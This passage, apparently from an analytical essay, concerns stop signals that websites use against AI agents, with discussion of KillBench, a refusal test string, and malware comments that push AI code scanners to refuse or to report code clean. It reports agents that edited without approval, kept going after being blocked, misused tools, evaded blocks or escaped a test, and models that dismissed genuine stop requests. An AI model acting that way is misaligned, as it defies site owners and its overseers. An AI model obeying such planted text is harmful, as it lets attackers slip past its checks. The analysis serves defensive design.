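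Text in a decoy can be evidence about the operator because harmful agents are more likely than benign ones to open the decoy. If 100 agents in 10,000 are harmful, and 90 per cent of harmful agents and 1 per cent of benign ones open a decoy, as assumed earlier, then 90 harmful and 99 benign agents will open it. An agent that knows it is reading a decoy can infer a 48 per cent chance (90/189) that its task is harmful, up from 1 per cent. That probability is a good reason for the agent to stop and ask, even if it takes no orders from the decoy's author.

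Tracebit's context bombs mostly provide no evidence about whether an agent has permission to act. For example, a paragraph about dangerous biology placed in a password store has no bearing on whether the agent may read the passwords. A more discerning model could dismiss that paragraph, but it would still have reason to consider a true statement about consent.

It is uncertain whether today's models weigh a stop signal in this way. Lee and colleagues designed AutoGuard to find a text that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, whereas their handwritten order is only a command to obey. They note that AutoGuard's text stopped fewer benign tasks than the order did, which suggests that the model exercised some judgement. But the text still stopped most benign tasks, so the model can't have judged very carefully. The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle this either. When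 the default agent halted at the legal notice, it cited the notice in 36 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but an agent can cite a text because it found the reason convincing or because it treated the order as binding.

"Felt" may be the wrong word for a model, but the experimental difficulty remains. A cleaner test would use a text that contains only true statements about the page and no instructions, and would compare harmful tasks with benign ones.

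The reasons a page gives for stopping can also be false. A hotel could claim that its rival's booking page is a scam, and an agent that believed every such claim would be as easy to manipulate as one that obeyed every order. The agent would have to consider how the writer could know this and what the writer stands to gain.

### Whether KillBench measures corrigibility

Lee and colleagues call KillBench the first empirical benchmark of corrigibility for language-model agents. But a corrigible agent defers to those entitled to correct it. KillBench's agents cannot verify who wrote the stop signal, and they get the same credit for halting no matter who wrote it.

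An agent that halts at 95 per cent of all stop requests would score 95 per cent on KillBench. An agent that halts at 95 per cent of requests with a valid signature from somebody entitled to stop it, and at 2 per cent of the rest, would score only 2 per cent, because KillBench's signals carry no such signature. Yet most operators would consider the second agent corrigible and the first unreliable.

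Lee and colleagues describe the prepared agents as more incorrigible because they disregard stop signals on web pages. But their operator told them to disregard those signals, and they might stop at once if the operator asked.

The differences between models can also be interpreted in more than one way. Averaged over all signals and types of agent, the conditional halt rate was 46.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, 25.7 per cent for the Qwen model with its safety training, 19.0 per cent for the uncensored Qwen model and 8.9 per cent for Gemma. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training contributes to "external corrigibility" but does not determine it. The models may instead differ in how readily they mistake text on a page for a message from someone in charge. Lee and colleagues' explanation for the uncensored agent's halts supports this interpretation, since they think the agent still took the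 order and AutoGuard's text for messages from a developer.

A site owner who only wants to know whether agents will stop can rely on the halt rates. They would be a poor training target for a developer, because a model can most easily score high by stopping for anyone. A test of corrigibility would need requests from people with and without the authority to make them. Subtracting the halt rate for unauthorized requests from the rate for authorized ones would give 0 points for the first agent in the example and 93 for the second.

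The university has some authority because it owns the site. It can ask a visitor to leave, as a shopkeeper can, but a stop signal roughly demands that the agent abandon its whole task, which is like a shopkeeper ordering a customer to give up the rest of her errands. People who leave comments on the site don't gain the university's authority by doing so.

### Anthropic's test string

For a time, one stop signal worked without the model having to accept anyone's authority. Anthropic documented a string that made its service end a Claude session whenever it appeared in the model's context. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the string was for testing. A developer's program has to cope when Anthropic's filter cuts off a reply halfway, and the string let the developer trigger a cutoff without writing a harmful request.

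Early in 2026, site owners began putting the string on their pages. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of his site because he was getting a lot of spam from language models. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the chat paused and showed a message about safety filters. He noticed that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again, so he expected the string to take a few days to have its full effect. It could reduce spam only from people who had Claude read his blog first. One commenter guessed that Anthropic would take about two days to notice and respond.

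Anyone who could get text into Claude's context could also use the string. Frichette warned that one copy of the string could keep a service down until someone cleared the conversation history, and that users could stop a program that enforces rules from examining their messages. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, considered software that uses a model to assess documents or code. If a document contained the string, the assessment could end before any checks ran, and the record might look like a normal completion. Both were warning about what could happen, although Frichette also refers to malware that used the technique.

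The best-documented use of the string against a working agent was on Wikipedia in March 2026. TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude, was writing articles about AI safety and forecasting. Its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the subjects, and it lacked the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged its writing as machine-made on 6 March, and that the agent then disclosed what it was. An editor posted the string on the agent's talk page, where editors leave messages, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

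Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked on the agent's talk page what it had been for, and the agent replied at length. Somebody posted the string again, but this time the agent kept going and complained about that editor's conduct. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

Accounts differ on whether the string worked. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) confirms that an editor used it but reports that it failed. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, also claims that it had no effect. But another post by TomWikiAssist, *The Refusal String Attack*, says that a session ended every time the agent's software fetched the talk page.

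The Wikipedian offers the most likely explanation. The editor whom the agent had accused found evidence in public records of changes to the agent's code that the operator had altered the software between the two attempts. According to *The Refusal String Attack*, the altered software removed the string before the model could read it. The agent's posts are weak evidence by themselves, because a language model wrote them and, as Gizmodo reports, the operator told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" blogging about the episode. But the code changes and the agent's first silence both fit this explanation.

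Finding the cause took twelve hours, according to *The Refusal String Attack*. The sessions ended without an error message, and removing Wikipedia from the agent's goals did not help. The operator also had to clear the agent's context, which apparently still contained the string from earlier runs.

On its own blog, the agent called the block fair. The editors had authority over Wikipedia, but the string could also end sessions that had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Blocking the account and then its talk page was closer to what the editors were entitled to do, and it worked after the string had failed. The agent still complained on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

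According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed its service by May 2026 so that the string no longer ended sessions. While it worked, the string was a more reliable way to stop an agent than giving it an order or a reason, because the provider's filter ended the session regardless of what the model would have done. But anyone could trigger the filter by writing the string, which is hard for a company to accept when its customers use Claude to read web pages, support tickets and logs that strangers can write in.

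### Malware that tries to make the analyst refuse

Other attackers have tried to stop useful AI systems with ordinary text about forbidden subjects, which does not depend on one company's test feature. Security firms use language models to judge whether suspicious code is dangerous. If an attacker can make the model refuse, his code may get through unread. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, calls attempts to obstruct such analysis "AI-analysis evasion".

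*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a case from June in which a malware developer put fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons in a comment at the start of a program. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text could only affect a reader of the code. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) credits the security firm Socket with finding such text in a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Another firm, StepSecurity, studied the same attacks and found instructions telling the model to report the package as clean.

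Government-linked groups have tried it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* reports that SentinelLabs found 38 fake system messages in Mac malware that it links to North Korea. The messages described faults that might persuade an AI tool to abandon its analysis. SentinelLabs noted that Check Point and others had documented simpler versions, with a single block of text, since 2025.

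Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes a similar discovery by the security firm ESET in an attack on targets in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group had added a comment about nuclear weapons to a script that installs malware. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Its *GuardBreaker* (2026) observes that a model's refusal to help build a nuclear weapon could itself benefit the attackers.

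None of these accounts reports that the text got malware past a working defence. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, the technique is practical against systems that naively rely on a language model for the first check, but conventional detection still works. The attackers evidently thought it was worth the small effort of adding a few lines of text.

A context bomb, which protects a company from an intruder, works in the same way as a GuardBreaker comment, which protects the intruder. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that the attacker wants a refusal, which is supposed to be the safe outcome. If a provider made its filter less sensitive so that analysts could read code containing GuardBreaker comments, context bombs might also become less effective.

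A model would do better to treat the text as evidence. A passage about nuclear weapons in an unrelated script is no reason to stop reading, and a human analyst would find it suspicious. According to ITmedia, ESET recommends something similar for whole systems, with further checks whenever a model returns no result. Olejnik recommends recording the assessment as incomplete and trying another method, a rule that would make the attacker's text draw attention to his code.

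### What robots.txt shows about voluntary signals

The web already has one agreed signal for automated visitors, a file called robots.txt in which a site's owner lists the pages they should leave alone. It works only if the visitor reads the file and complies. Search engines have a reason to comply because they need site owners to keep letting them in, but an agent doing a single task loses much less if a site blocks it.

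Some site owners no longer ask AI agents to stop and block them instead. The technical blog Wandering Thoughts refuses visitors whose declared names appear on a public list of AI crawlers, and shows them a notice titled *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent*. Its owner blames "extensive abuses by LLM crawlers". This method blocks only agents that identify themselves honestly, which are also the ones most likely to have respected a request.

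Large companies' agents can also break a site's rules. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if they disclose that they are bots and its volunteers approve them. An investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that agents operated by OpenAI had attempted edits without following those rules (Greig, 2026). In some of these edits, the agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation also found unsuccessful attempts to compromise a note-taking tool that it hosts.

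These rules are separate from robots.txt, but they also depend on cooperation. OpenAI is a well-known company with a reputation to protect, so one would expect it to follow voluntary rules if anyone did. A promise from the company would have helped only if something outside the agents had enforced it.

Other operators do not try to cooperate. In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and routed its traffic through home internet connections, according to The Wikipedian. These cases suggest that a site owner with something valuable to protect should not rely on a request alone. There are too few of them to show what share of agents follow a site's rules, and the agents that get caught may not be typical.

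### What an authenticated stop channel would need

Lee and colleagues regard their stop signals as a stopgap until the web has an authenticated channel through which sites can state machine-readable constraints that agents must honour. In the meantime, they suggest a shared library of stop signals, which a content delivery network (a company that serves pages on behalf of many sites) could add to pages and update as models change. The university would then not have to maintain its own text, but agents' developers and attackers would both know where to find the library.

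An authenticated channel would first have to prove who sent the stop signal. Browsers already check certificates showing that a page came from the university's domain. But the certificate covers everything on the page, including a stranger's comment, so it cannot show that the university itself sent the signal. The signal would need its own signature and should travel separately from the page's text, much as telephone companies moved their control tones off the voice line.

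Having the harness check the signature would be safer than leaving the check to the model, since some models in *ShutdownMod* dismissed genuine stop requests without checking them. A harness can check every time and, if the signature is valid, could stop sending page requests without involving the model.

A valid signature would prove that the request came from the university, but not that the university has the right to stop the organiser's whole project. The channel would therefore need to limit what each sender can order. A site owner could reasonably tell an agent to leave the site, stay out of certain pages or stop collecting addresses there. Ending the task everywhere should require an order from the operator, the provider or an official with legal authority. A malicious site could then turn agents away from its own pages but not halt their work elsewhere.

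A website's power to stop agents with a signed signal needs exceptions. A regulator's agent might visit a shop's website to look for illegal charges, and the shop could use a validly signed signal to send it away. An agent that scans files for malware should not take orders from a file's author. Such agents need permission to continue, and somebody has to decide who gets it, because otherwise fraudsters will claim to be inspectors.

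The order should also include an explanation. TomWikiAssist's operator reportedly needed twelve hours to find out why its sessions were ending. If the organiser received a signed message naming the sender, the rule and the affected pages, they would know within seconds that the university objects to having its addresses collected, and could write to the department or challenge the decision. A record of each order would help identify site owners who misuse the channel.

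Providers would then have to honour the channel. Anthropic's test string shows that a provider can make a stop signal dependable by acting on it outside the model. But Anthropic could withdraw that feature at any time, and customers may prefer an agent that finishes the job to one that obeys every website. A legal duty could keep providers from ignoring the channel to win customers. None of the kill-switch laws and bills described earlier creates such a duty towards site owners.

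Site owners could also admit agents that prove they honour the channel and refuse other automated visitors, which would give developers a commercial reason to support it. Wikipedia does something similar on a small scale by approving bots. This arrangement would be fairer to the organiser than a stop signal, because her agent could open the staff page and learn the conditions in advance.

The channel would still fail to stop any agent whose operator controls the harness and does not want to support the channel. The fraudster can run an open-weight model in his own harness and present it as an ordinary browser. He would then ignore the university's signed order. If 60 of 100 harmful agents ran on services that honoured the channel, it could stop at most 60, and fewer once their operators moved elsewhere.

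The channel could also fail to reach agents on services that honour it. An agent that takes the addresses from a search engine's stored copy never contacts the university's server, so it may never receive the order. An agent that escapes from a developer's test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may no longer be using the connection on which the developer enforces the channel. The university would then have to refuse the agent's requests, if it could recognise them, and find someone who controlled the agent and was willing to stop it.
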